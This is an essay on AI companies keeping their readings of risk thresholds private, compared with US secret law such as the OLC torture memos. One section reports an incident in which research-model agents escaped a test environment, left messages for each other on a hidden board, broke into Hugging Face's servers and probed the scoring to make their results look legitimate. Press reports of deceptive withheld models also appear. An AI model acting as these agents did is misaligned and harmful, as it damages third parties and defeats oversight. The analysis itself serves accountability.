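In May 2025, Anthropic loosened the security requirements of its ASL-3 standard eight days before activating the standard for its new model Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 was the third level of protections in Anthropic's policy, required for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Its security requirements were meant to stop attackers from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who has them to run it. Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on May 14, no longer required protection against employees who already had access to the systems that process the weights.

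The change may have been right on its merits. It is very hard to stop a determined employee who needs access to the weights for legitimate work, and Anthropic wrote in the same version that its safeguards should be proportional to the risk. The standard still aimed to make the company "highly protected against non-state attackers". But the timing leaves open whether Anthropic had come to think the old requirement unnecessary or had found that it could not meet it in time. If a model needed ASL-3 and Anthropic could not implement it immediately, the policy required the company to reduce the risk by other means in the meantime. Using that provision, unlike narrowing the standard, would have meant admitting that the company did not yet meet the standard.

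Anthropic made this change in a public document, so outsiders could compare the versions and object to the new one. But they could not see how well Anthropic's security met the old version's requirements, which they would need to know to judge why the company changed it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Disputes over wording concern models that outsiders know about, but in July 2026 a model unknown outside OpenAI broke into another company's computer systems.

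OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which a model must turn a software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden string as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main model involved was Internal Model 1, a research model that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents, copies of a model working independently, rarely gave up on those 198 tasks.

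The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could install software through an internal service. They found previously unknown flaws in that service and used the service to reach the internet and leave messages for each other. On July 10, one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed. The next day, agents used these credentials and other previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling a single server process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 server processes and copied four private code repositories.

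*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarized an analysis by the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research. The two organizations found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack. The agents already knew how to produce the hidden strings. They attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation scored answers, so that they could make their results look legitimate.

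A company's determinations depend on the evidence that reaches the people who make them. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before anyone knew who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own models on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. For the first week, OpenAI's leaders did not know what had happened, so the company was not hiding anything from the public. But in late May an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, and the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the board.

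Several experts asked whether the models had already reached Critical. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, quoted Calvin as saying that "it looks awfully like" the unreleased model met the criteria. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the threshold supported this but saw room for dispute. The evidence fits one of the two ways of meeting the threshold better than the other.

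| Words of the threshold | Evidence that the model met them | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| *First way:* unknown flaws "of all severity levels" | The agents found and exploited several unknown flaws | Johnston suggested that the words might require flaws deep in an operating system; the one of that kind that OpenAI describes was already public |
| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | The agents got into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, among others | These may not be "many", or "critical" |
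| *Second way:* "novel strategies" carried out from end to end | The agents got from an isolated test environment to administrator access at another company | They relied partly on credentials that users had exposed |
| "hardened targets" | OpenAI itself wrote that agents could attack "hardened production environments" | OpenAI has published no test of what counts as hardened |
| "given only a high level desired goal" | Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face | OpenAI did not publish the prompt |

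Another doubt applies to the whole table, because the threshold describes what a model can do, but hundreds of agents carried out the attack and shared their discoveries. OpenAI wrote that this amplified their abilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". It had also given some of them far more computing effort than its customers can buy. But under the framework, testers are meant to draw out a model's full ability, and attackers could also run hundreds of copies. On balance, the second way of meeting the threshold looks satisfied, or close enough that OpenAI could hardly have ruled it out. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that, based on preliminary evidence, it could not rule out Critical for Astra.

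### Whether OpenAI ever answered

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the threshold. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report. OpenAI (2026) updated its first account of the incident on July 28 to say that it would take the completed review to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee "under our Preparedness Framework". This suggested that an answer would follow.

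On August 7, OpenAI confirmed that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High and not Critical. On August 26, it published its long account of the incident and the technical report, but did not say in either one whether Internal Model 1 reached Critical. The technical report covers the model's size, its training, who used it and what it did, but gives no threshold level. OpenAI wrote in the report that its safety bodies had reviewed the investigation and the planned improvements, and that the Safety Advisory Group's job includes assessing frontier models' abilities. It did not report a finding by the group about this model.

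OpenAI came closest to answering on September 1, when it called Astra "the first model we are designating at this level", which means it had not designated Internal Model 1 as Critical. OpenAI does not seem to have said why. It may have assessed Internal Model 1 and placed it below Critical, or never made a determination about it.

If OpenAI found the model below Critical, it reads the threshold strictly enough to exclude a model that drove this attack, and outsiders should expect it to rate other models the same way. That finding would need explaining, because OpenAI counted Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system in favor of a Critical rating. OpenAI might say that those targets were harder, but its specialists had given Astra the browser's source code, while the July models got into real systems without source code.

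If OpenAI made no determination, the framework may have a gap for research models. It covers internal-only agents that substantially advance the frontier. In July OpenAI described the unreleased model as "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but in August it called the model comparable in scale to Sol and said only a small number of staff used it. Someone could cite the July description to argue that the framework covered the model, or the August one to argue that it did not.

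A Critical rating would have changed little for the model itself after July, because OpenAI stopped all training and use of it on July 25 and locked its weights away. The rating would have mattered more before the break-in, because it requires safeguards during development. OpenAI can fairly defend the timing by saying that it was running the evaluation to find out what the model could do, and could not have acted on a result it did not have. But this also means that a test for dangerous abilities may need strong protections before anyone knows the outcome. OpenAI has since required monitoring for evaluations in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools.

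The break-in also revived the February dispute. Johnston told Nolan that the model "clearly has long-range autonomy", so the misalignment safeguards should have been in place even under OpenAI's reading of the framework. OpenAI later confirmed that its monitors of the models' reasoning did not run on these evaluations and that it left out other protections that it gives its customers. OpenAI could still argue that testing a research model is not "large-scale internal deployment". The framework doesn't define that phrase, and METR and Redwood counted more than a thousand agents that had used the message board.

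Outsiders still learned a great deal about the incident. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, which METR called an excellent precedent. However, Forlini reported that OpenAI asked the two organizations to examine only July 7 to 13, which excluded the early signs in May. She also noted that OpenAI left out the exact prompt it gave the agents and did not respond when asked about it. The prompt could help settle whether the agents acted on "only a high level desired goal", which is relevant to whether the model crossed the threshold.

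OpenAI's statement that Astra "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face" was accurate but omitted a related incident. On July 19, agents running another unreleased model from the same family as Astra gained administrator control of a group of machines inside OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed this on August 26, after its August 7 announcement about Astra. It stressed that the model had different final training from Astra, and the agents had relied on keys and code that others had left behind, so their success is limited evidence of Astra's abilities. The incident was still relevant to judging the August 7 announcement.

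Outsiders had sources besides OpenAI for judging what such models could do. Writing for the research organization Epoch AI, Barry (2026) argued in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and public benchmarks had already suggested that frontier models could carry out this kind of attack. People can estimate the abilities of unreleased models from those of released ones, but they cannot use this method to work out whether a company has made a determination or how it interpreted the threshold.

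### Models known from press reports

Internal Model 1 became publicly known because its victim noticed the attack. Most unreleased models attract less attention. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) noted that companies keep every major model internal for months before release, partly for safety testing. It also argued that companies would increasingly keep their best models to themselves, since a model that speeds up AI research is worth more if competitors cannot use it. By late 2026 the press was reporting on such models.

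On September 28, 2026, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. On November 24, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had proved hard to control in tests. Axios also reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

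OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is partly good news, because the company tested a model, disliked the results and did not sell it. But companies publish determinations mainly when they release models, so the determination for a withheld model is less likely to become public. Readers could make a fair guess about GPT-6.1 Astra's cybersecurity rating, since OpenAI rated both GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra Critical. They would have no such basis for guessing about a withheld model that was far ahead of anything on sale.

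Reports about alignment also do not establish whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because a model that misbehaves in tests can be incapable of catastrophic harm, and a well-behaved one can be very dangerous if people misuse it. The press reports did not reveal which thresholds these models had crossed, though they gave outsiders reason to ask.

### The value of a bare "not crossed"

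A company may also announce a determination in a statement with little detail. For example, the introduction to the GPT-5.3-Codex system card includes the sentence "It does not reach High capability on AI self-improvement." From that sentence alone, readers cannot tell how close the model came to the threshold or how likely the company's tests were to detect it if the model had crossed.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose two rival companies, Larkfield and Norbury, each assess 1,000 models, of which 200 have crossed a threshold. Before any testing, the chance that a given model has crossed is therefore 20%. Both companies correctly identify 95% of the models that have not crossed. Larkfield, whose tests are hurried, misses 30% of the models that have crossed, while Norbury misses 5%.

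| | Larkfield | Norbury |
|---|---|---|
| Models that crossed, but that the company calls "not crossed" | 30% of 200 = 60 | 5% of 200 = 10 |
| Models that did not cross, and that the company calls "not crossed" | 95% of 800 = 760 | 95% of 800 = 760 |
| All verdicts of "not crossed" | 820 | 770 |
| Share of those verdicts that are wrong | 60 ÷ 820 = 7.3% | 10 ÷ 770 = 1.3% |

A "not crossed" verdict from Larkfield is more than five times as likely to be wrong as one from Norbury, but both companies publish the same words. A reader who sees only the verdict can't tell which kind of company issued it. If the reader thinks the two kinds are equally common, the best estimate of the chance of error is 70 in 1,590, or 4.4%, which is too high for Norbury and too low for Larkfield.

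Waiting for a track record would not help much. Larkfield says "not crossed" in 82% of cases and Norbury in 77%. An observer would need roughly a thousand verdicts from each company to reliably tell those rates apart, but real companies release a handful of major models a year.

A verdict of "not crossed" also becomes less reliable as models improve. If half of the models have crossed the threshold instead of a fifth, Larkfield's "not crossed" is wrong 24% of the time and Norbury's 5%, even though neither company's testing is any worse. Readers may therefore need more than a bare verdict for later models, even if it was enough for early ones.

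The figures for Larkfield and Norbury are made up. No company publishes its real rate of missed crossings, which would be hard to calculate because nobody has a large set of models whose true abilities are known. But even rough evidence helps. OpenAI rated GPT-5.2-Codex, the predecessor of GPT-5.3-Codex, below High for cybersecurity because its operations were not consistent enough. OpenAI measures consistency partly with a test of attacks on web applications, on which the older model scored 87% and the newer one 90%. OpenAI ran each of the test's 34 challenges three times, for 102 attempts, so the gap is about three attempts. OpenAI called the two results comparable. The Safety Advisory Group also weighed other evidence, so this gap may not have decided the rating. But a reader who knows the scores will treat the "not crossed" verdict for GPT-5.2-Codex as a close call, which the verdict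 alone doesn't show.

Publishing only verdicts also weakens companies' incentive to pay for better tests. Norbury's tests are better than Larkfield's, but outsiders have no reason to trust Norbury more based on its verdicts alone. It could set itself apart by publishing its evidence, or by running its tests on a model already known to have crossed the threshold and reporting how often they detect the crossing. Larkfield would have less reason to do the same because its tests are weaker.

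## The arguments against secret law and how far they apply to companies

OpenAI has not said whether Internal Model 1 reached the Critical threshold, and it is not obvious that the company owes anyone an answer. Legal scholars have explained in some detail why a government should tell people its rules. Some of their reasons depend on powers that only governments have, but others would apply to any organization that makes risky decisions in private.

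Like Goitein, Manes (2018) in *Secret Law* counts as law any general rule that officials treat as binding on themselves, whatever the document containing it is called. Larkfield's ruling that a restart is human help would meet a similar test if the company's staff applied the ruling to every later model. But the case against secret law depends on how the secrecy affects people, so we could not tell from this test alone whether Larkfield has wronged anyone.

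### Three complaints about secret law

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* that a ruler who keeps the rules secret has failed to make law at all. Publication was one of eight conditions that he thought a system of rules had to meet. As Goitein recounts, he thought publication was worthwhile even if only one person in a hundred looked the rules up, because it also exposes laws to criticism and makes it harder for officials to ignore them. His argument contains early forms of three complaints about secret law, not all of which apply to companies.

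The most familiar argument against secret law is that people can't follow or use rules they can't see. Manes gives the example of the No-Fly List, which the US government uses to stop suspected terrorists from flying. For years the government disclosed that it put people on its watch lists on "reasonable suspicion", but not what it had to suspect them of. An FBI agent put a Stanford graduate student on the No-Fly List because he misunderstood a form, and the mistake came to light only at trial, after about eight years of litigation. Someone in her position can't avoid doing whatever gets people listed, or show that officials broke their own rules.

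Another complaint is that voters can't correct a law they don't know about. FISC's reading of "relevant" was still secret when the surveillance law came up for renewal, and campaigners focused on the threat to library records, not phone records. Manes judges that years of their lobbying were "almost completely beside the point".

Christopher Kutz, a law professor at Berkeley whom Goitein quotes, thinks secret law would harm citizens even if they had no vote on it. In his view, laws express what a society stands for, so people who don't know their country's laws can't tell whether they agree with what it stands for. On this view, even someone who will never be interrogated has a stake in whether the state permits torture.

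The third complaint is that reasoning gets worse when nobody outside can challenge it. *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020) notes that giving reasons in public can improve decisions, deter abuses of power and keep officials closer to legal standards. Outside experts may see consequences that insiders missed or kept quiet about. After the phone-records program leaked, computer scientists showed that its rules probably let analysts search the calling histories of millions of people, although the agency had marked only a few thousand numbers as suspicious. Manes adds, following the legal scholar Gillian Metzger, that checks inside a government depend on checks from outside, because officials review a colleague's work more carefully when they expect someone else to review theirs.

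Critics of secret law support this complaint mainly by citing bad opinions that later became public, such as the OLC memoranda on torture, which a later head of the office withdrew as "sloppily reasoned". These cases show that secret reasoning can be very poor, but not how much worse it is on average, because sound opinions that stay secret can't be counted and those that leak attract little attention.

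### Shallow and deep secrets

All three complaints depend on how much outsiders know. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) builds on a distinction between shallow and deep secrets that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced in 1988. Suppose an employee's boss held a closed meeting about her performance. If she knows the meeting happened but not what was said, the discussion is a shallow secret, and she can ask about it, guess at it or prepare for bad news. If she doesn't know there was a meeting, the secret is deep, and she can't do any of these things.

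Scheppele wrote about disputes between private parties, such as the two sides of a contract. She concluded that deep secrets are presumptively unjust, and that someone with a plausible claim to the hidden information has a stronger case that a deep secret is fraud. Scholars applied the distinction to private dealings before they applied it to governments.

Pozen treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree. A government secret is deeper when fewer people know that something is being withheld, when those people are more alike, when they know less about it, and when they find out later. He imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If a few Justice Department lawyers learn of it, the number of people who know hardly changes, but the secret becomes much less deep because the lawyers' job is to enforce the law and they may try to stop the plot. If the public learns of the plot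 the day after the killing, the secret was still deep while the killing could have been prevented.

By this standard, OpenAI's reading of its misalignment rule for GPT-5.3-Codex was not entirely shallow, because it came out only with the model.

How deep a secret is also depends on how broadly one describes it. It is widely known that AI companies have unreleased models, but outsiders may have no idea that a particular model exists, or that a committee has argued over whether it can break into hardened systems. Admitting that it has unreleased models does not make a company's more specific secrets shallow.

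Pozen doubts that secret laws are ever very deep secrets, because the people who enforce a law have to know what it says. This argument applies less to companies. When a company decides that a model has not crossed a risk threshold, nobody has to do anything differently, so the decision can stay within a small committee. If that decision is wrong, the error can therefore be a deeper secret than most secret laws.

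Rudesill (2015), in *Coming to Terms with Secret Law*, proposes ways to keep such secrets shallow. According to Just Security's *Secret Law, Targeting, and the Problem of Standards*, Rudesill accepts that some secret law will exist and wants to govern it more consistently. Public law would override secret law, and no secret law could create a crime. The government would announce each new secret law without revealing its contents. In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network (2016), Rudesill suggests that the Justice Department could post a notice when it issues a secret opinion, so citizens could ask Congress to review it. Secret laws would expire or become public after a fairly short time, such as four years.

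A company could copy most of this with little effort. Larkfield could announce that its committee ruled on Heron on March 3 and settled the meaning of one term in the framework. It could also promise to publish the ruling within a year. A four-year limit would be too long for AI companies, because the model would be several generations out of date by then.

But notices alone would not be enough. The campaigners who worried about library records knew that the court was interpreting the law in secret, and they still guessed wrong. Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall, points out that shallow secrets can conceal illegal conduct too. Outsiders who know that a secret exists can ask about it, but they still need an answer or someone with the power to demand one.

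### The case for secrecy

Adversaries who can read the rules on what a government may do know better what to expect from it. If the tax authorities published exactly how they choose whom to audit, cheats would arrange their affairs to avoid being chosen. Even a shallow secret can give something away. In Pozen's example, if the president announces that the United States will remove the prime minister "by any means necessary", thousands of people can pool what they know and get closer to uncovering the plot. On this view, no disclosure about a sensitive enough operation is safe, and only the people running it can judge how sensitive it is.

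Secrecy may also improve decisions. Officials who know their words will stay private can consider unpopular options, admit doubts and change their minds. Pozen cites an argument by the legal scholar William Stuntz that too much openness pushes officials to decide things informally, leaving no record. Withholding whole documents also costs less than paying someone to review them line by line.

Some defenders of secret law go further and say that the public would misuse what it learned. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, whom Manes discusses, argues that well-meaning people may destroy a law that serves their interests. Governments seldom say this openly, though it probably influences them. Manes replies that when secret American programs came to light after 2001, lawmakers usually approved them with minor changes. This suggests that officials overestimate how much the public would overreact,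 but also that disclosure achieves less than its supporters hope.

Fuller himself allowed for some secrecy when "grim necessity" demanded it. According to *The Many Faces of Secrecy*, his example was research into a new military weapon, and he may have had the Manhattan Project in mind. An AI company could argue that its work is comparably dangerous, but the Manhattan Project responded to an emergency and lasted a few years, while companies expect to keep making determinations for as long as they build models.

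Manes's main answer to the security argument is that it justifies less secrecy than it seems to, because a general rule can usually be disclosed without revealing the operation it governs. For years the government withheld its rules for handling Americans' messages collected while spying on foreigners. Those rules mostly described how it protected Americans and revealed little about how it intercepted messages. Police departments publish their use-of-force policies, even though a suspect could in theory exploit them. The security argument is strongest for very detailed rules, such as instructions for installing a particular surveillance tool.

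He gives a similar answer about candor. Officials can debate in private and still publish the rule they settle on, without saying who argued for what. Any passages in an opinion that mention options the government rejected can be removed.

Goitein adds that the government kept some of its surveillance programs after they became public and continued to call them effective. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since officials who want to keep a program have a strong incentive to call it effective, and nobody can count the plots they missed because the targets had read about it. Her better point is that the rules for ordinary wiretaps have been public for decades, and nobody in the intelligence agencies argues that they should have been secret.

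### Which complaints apply to companies

The objection that people can't follow secret rules has little force for the general public, because outsiders can't break a company's framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It does apply to employees, who have to carry out their company's policy. An engineer who suspects that the company has broken a rule needs to know how the company interprets it. OpenAI partly meets this need by letting employees request a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's findings.

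Kutz's objection to secret law does not apply to companies either. Larkfield's interpretation of "many" does not show what a society stands for, and a person who dislikes Larkfield's values still belongs to their political community.

Companies also have no electorate. Customers can leave and investors can sell, but neither group represents the people whom a dangerous model would put at risk. But voters do choose the legislators who decide whether to let companies assess their own models. If a company's private interpretations make a framework weaker than it looks, legislators may keep a system that they would otherwise have changed. Campaigners made a similar argument about library records in 2010. This risk gives the public a claim to know how companies interpret their thresholds and what they generally conclude, but not a say in each determination.

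Companies interpret rules in private all the time. A restaurant owner has some view of what the hygiene code means by "clean", and nobody calls that view secret law, but a hygiene inspector will eventually apply the city's reading instead. An AI company is more like a government agency in this respect, because it usually writes the threshold, decides what it means and applies it to its own model. If no inspector or court has said what "hardened" means, the company's reading is the only one in force.

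Laws that hold companies to their published frameworks, such as California's SB 53, could turn a company's interpretation of its own promise into an interpretation of a legal duty, which a court could in principle reject. But the state can only challenge an interpretation it knows about, so these laws make it more important for someone outside the company to see how it interprets its thresholds.

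Outsiders would also bear most of the harm from a mistake. Manes argues that the case against secrecy gets stronger the more a rule affects the public. Secret rules about whom a drone may kill are much harder to defend than secret rules about how to maintain the drone. Most victims of the severe harm described in OpenAI's thresholds would be neither its employees nor its customers. This argument applies even if the company has no authority over the people at risk.

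Scheppele's work supplies another argument against secrecy that also applies to companies. When a company publishes a threshold, it invites people to rely on it. Lawmakers may hold off on stricter rules, and businesses may buy the product, because they believe the company will act when a model becomes dangerous. If the company then secretly interprets the threshold in a way nobody would have expected, the published text misleads them. Only a company that publishes something can mislead people in this way, so critics will find it easier to attack than a company that publishes nothing. But the silent company still exposes outsiders to the risk, so it has no better claim to secrecy.

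The objection that secret reasoning goes unchallenged applies to companies with almost no change. A committee in any organization can miss its own mistakes, and a company has a direct financial interest in finding that its model has not crossed a risk threshold. Pozen observes that Congress contains rival parties that gain from exposing each other's secrets. Rival AI companies have a similar motive, but they do not sit on each other's safety committees.

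Companies have one reason for secrecy that governments mostly lack, which is that competitors could profit from what they disclose. This justifies withholding some of the evidence, such as the techniques used to draw out a model's abilities. It hardly justifies withholding how a company interprets a word like "many" in its threshold, because a rival gains nothing by learning that. Self-improvement is a harder case. If a company announced that its models had doubled the pace of its research, competitors would learn something valuable from the outcome alone.

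The security argument is also slightly different for companies. Announcing that a model has a dangerous capability tells thieves that it is worth stealing, though they may well have guessed that already. If a company publishes its test questions, the answers may end up in its next model's training data, which would ruin the test. OpenAI had this problem with the public test on which Astra scored perfectly. Both are reasons to withhold particular evidence, but a company can do so and still publish its interpretations and scores.

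Manes offers five measures for judging how troubling a secret law is. They help to separate two cases that both look like company secrecy: OpenAI's reading of its misalignment rule in February 2026, and a hypothetical decision, never announced, that an unreleased model has not crossed a threshold.

| Measure | A secret law is more troubling when | OpenAI's reading of the misalignment rule | An unannounced "not crossed" |
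|---|---|---|---|
| External effects | It affects the public directly | Possibly large, because the rule guards against models that escape control | Possibly large, even without a release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed |
| Novelty | Nobody could foresee it from the public text | Fairly high, because the list of safeguards does not mention autonomy | Outsiders can't tell |
| Granularity | The government describes it only in general terms | OpenAI published the condition but has no definitive measure of autonomy | The company discloses nothing |
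| Duration | The secrecy has no end date | Short, because OpenAI published the reading on release | Indefinite |
| Depth | Few people know that it exists | Shallow after release | Deep |

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex attracted more criticism than most unannounced decisions ever will, because critics had something to read. By these measures, though, an unannounced decision is more worrying. Outsiders who judge companies by their number of public disputes will tend to blame those that disclose their decisions rather than those that keep them secret.

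### Whether disclosure discourages testing

If a company has to publish bad results, it may stop looking for them. This objection to mandatory publication is more serious for AI companies than for governments, because the evidence against a company usually comes from tests it chose to run.

Suppose Norbury is considering a thorough test that costs $2 million. It thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has crossed a threshold, which the test would certainly reveal. If the model has crossed it, finding out before release would save Norbury $30 million after paying for safeguards. But if Norbury has to publish the finding, it will lose $25 million in sales. The table compares its options under four rules, in millions of dollars.

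| Rule | Value of testing | Value of not testing | What Norbury does |
|---|---|---|---|
| It need not publish anything | 20% × 30 − 2 = 4 | 0 | Tests |
| It must publish a crossing | 20% × (30 − 25) − 2 = −1 | 0 | Does not test |
| It must publish every result, and a well-supported "not crossed" earns it 2 | 20% × 5 + 80% × 2 − 2 = 0.6 | 0 | Tests |
| It must publish a crossing and say whether it ran the test, and admitting that it did not costs it 3 | −1 | −3 | Tests |

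A duty to publish only crossings makes Norbury worse off if it tests, so it prefers not to. The problem disappears if good results also bring a reward, or if Norbury has to admit that it skipped the test. But if publishing a crossing cost $40 million instead of $25 million, neither remedy would work, and Norbury would avoid the test under all three disclosure rules. Norbury also counts only its own losses. If it counted the harm to everyone else, and that harm were large enough, the test would be worth running under every rule.

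In the example, the $25 million is a cost of publicity. In practice, much of the cost of crossing a threshold comes from the safeguards, such as the monitoring and delays that OpenAI accepted for Astra. A company that kept its finding secret would still bear this cost if it followed its framework. Secrecy would save it that money only if it also skipped the safeguards, which is the kind of failure that disclosure is meant to expose.

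Goitein considers a similar objection about government lawyers. If agencies had to publish binding legal opinions, officials might stop asking for them or take advice over the phone instead. Some officials blame information requests for a recent fall in the number of formal OLC opinions. Their account is some evidence for the objection, but they have an interest in it, and the number could have fallen for other reasons. Goitein answers that officials will keep asking because a legal opinion protects them if someone later accuses them of breaking the law. She would also require binding advice to be in writing and not let officials rely on unwritten advice to escape liability.

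This answer works for companies only if they also need the test for something. Their frameworks partly create that need, since a company that ignored its own commitment to test could now be breaking California law. But a company can run a weak test, or stop at the first low score. A stronger version of Goitein's remedy would treat a model as having crossed the threshold until the company had produced good evidence that it had not, so the company would gain nothing by remaining ignorant. Anthropic's 2024 requirement of an affirmative case was similar.

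Companies may also respond to disclosure by choosing vaguer words. A company worried about headlines can say that it "treated" a model as crossing a threshold rather than that the model "crossed" it, and one worried about lawsuits can write its next framework in terms that no court could apply. Requiring companies to publish their existing interpretations would help only if they have some. Manes notes an argument by the legal scholar Jonathan Hafetz that some supposed secret law is really a loose standard with no detailed rule behind it. The same may be true of a "holistic judgment" about whether a model is Critical. In that case, requiring the company to state what "many" means would still be useful because it would force the company to decide.

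Requiring a definite answer every time would be a mistake. OpenAI could treat Astra as High in biology as a precaution, so its safeguards did not have to wait for laboratory studies. If companies had to announce either "crossed" or "not crossed", some would delay both the announcement and the safeguards until they were sure. A better rule would let a company say with little explanation that it can't rule out a crossing, but would require it to explain how it interpreted the threshold and why it concluded "not crossed" when it gives that answer. Companies would then have to give the most explanation for the answer that is most convenient for them and hardest for outsiders to check.

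OpenAI's August 2026 announcement about Astra is some evidence that publicity does not always deter companies, since outsiders could not test the model themselves. But after the Hugging Face break-in, reporters and safety groups were already asking OpenAI about the Critical threshold. A company that nobody is watching would gain less from the same announcement.

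## What disclosure of US government legal opinions achieved

OpenAI chose to announce that Astra might be Critical. The US government has rarely disclosed its most sensitive legal opinions voluntarily, but leaks, lawsuits and settlements have made some of them public over the past fifty years. Outsiders usually saw only parts of an opinion, and what they were able to do with those parts is the best available evidence on partial disclosure.

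### How OLC writes and publishes opinions

An OLC opinion begins with a question from the White House or a federal agency, usually about whether the law allows a proposed action. Under guidance that David Barron issued as head of the office in 2010, OLC's lawyers normally ask for the agency's own legal analysis, consult other agencies with an interest in the answer, and have a second senior lawyer review the draft. They are supposed to give their best reading of the law even if it rules out what the agency wants to do.

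By custom, agencies follow OLC's answer. Watzel (2026), an OLC lawyer, stresses in a court filing, *Declaration of Ryan Watzel*, that OLC does not make policy, because an agency can still decide against something OLC considers lawful. But many of these questions never reach a court, and OLC's advice on them "may effectively be the final word on the controlling law", according to Barron's guidance, quoted in *Justice Department's "Secret Law" Still Prevalent, Documents Show*, an investigation by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. An opinion also protects the people who rely on it. Jack Goldsmith, who ran OLC in 2003 and 2004, called it an "advance pardon", according to Just Security, since prosecutors are unlikely to charge someone for doing what the Justice Department said was legal.

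OLC itself decides whether to publish an opinion, after consulting the agency that asked for it, so the agency whose conduct the opinion permits has a say in whether anyone else can read it. In 2008 an OLC official acknowledged that most of the office's memoranda remained confidential. Goitein, in her study for the Brennan Center, counted at least 74 OLC opinions, memoranda and letters on national security from 2002 to 2009 that were still classified in 2016. Watzel defends the practice with the familiar argument that officials who expected publication would avoid asking for written advice.

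### The interrogation memos

In the summer of 2002, the CIA wanted to know how harshly it could question a prisoner it believed was a senior member of Al Qaeda. Jay Bybee, then head of OLC, answered on August 1 in two memos that a deputy, John Yoo, had largely drafted. One, for the White House, interpreted the law against torture in general terms. The other, for the CIA, approved ten interrogation methods, including waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel he is drowning.

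US law defines torture as acts intended to cause "severe" pain or suffering, but it doesn't specify how bad physical pain must be to count as severe, so OLC had to decide. Bybee and Yoo concluded that the pain must be as intense as that of a serious injury, such as organ failure or even death. They took this standard from laws on health benefits, which list severe pain among the symptoms of a medical emergency and describe an emergency as a condition that could badly damage an organ if untreated. But those laws treat severe pain as a possible sign of an emergency, which doesn't mean that lesser pain can't be severe. A broken finger, for example, can hurt severely without threatening any organ.

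Bybee and Yoo also argued that Congress could not stop the president from ordering such interrogations in wartime. They did not discuss *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Lawyers usually start with that case when they ask whether Congress can limit a president's wartime powers.

Anyone with access to a law library could have found both faults, since neither involved secret facts. The memo for the White House was not classified, but it stayed out of public view for 22 months because only a small group of officials had it, and many of them wanted the answer it gave.

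*The Washington Post* published the memo in June 2004, and Goldsmith withdrew it that month. In December, OLC published a replacement that rejected the organ-failure standard and explained why the health laws did not support it. The change had other causes besides the leak. Goldsmith had found similar faults on his own after taking over the office, and in December 2003 he had told the Defense Department to stop relying on a related memo. Photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, in Iraq, had also come out a few weeks before the leak. Someone reading the memo afresh inside the office might have corrected it eventually, but the leak made OLC do so quickly and in public.

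The correction changed less than it seemed to. In a footnote to the replacement, OLC wrote that it had reviewed its earlier opinions on the treatment of prisoners and that their conclusions would be the same under the new standard. In May 2005 it secretly approved waterboarding and other harsh methods again. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that the 2005 opinions existed, and the government released them in 2009 in response to a lawsuit. Freedom of the Press Foundation notes that it took years of litigation and reporting to reveal what OLC had approved. Until then, people who had read the new definition of torture had good reason to think that the policy had changed too.

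This complicates the case for disclosing only how an organization interprets its rules. Once the interpretation was public, outsiders could show that it was wrong without secret evidence, but they could not tell what OLC allowed under the better definition. If Larkfield published its reading of "many" and "human help", outsiders would still need to see at least one application of that reading to know how much it restrained the company.

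### Working law

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. An exemption lets agencies withhold privileged documents, including confidential legal advice and advice officials receive before making a decision. The act also requires agencies to publish their final opinions and interpretations, even if no one requests them.

In *NLRB v. Sears* (1975), the Supreme Court distinguished an agency's internal advice from its law. The general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board decides whether to bring a case when someone accuses an employer or a union of an unfair practice. Sears, the retailer, wanted the memos explaining those decisions. The court ordered the release of memos that explained why the general counsel would not bring a case, because a refusal was the agency's final decision on the matter. It did not order the release of memos that explained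 why he would, because a decision to go ahead only started a proceeding, at the end of which the board would publish its own ruling. In a passage that Just Security quotes, the court held that agencies must disclose "all opinions and interpretations that embody [the agencies'] effective law and policy", which lawyers call working law.

The distinction in *Sears* fits company determinations well. A finding that a model has crossed a threshold leads to further steps, but a finding that it has not can be the company's final decision, so by the logic of *Sears* it is the finding that most needs published reasons.

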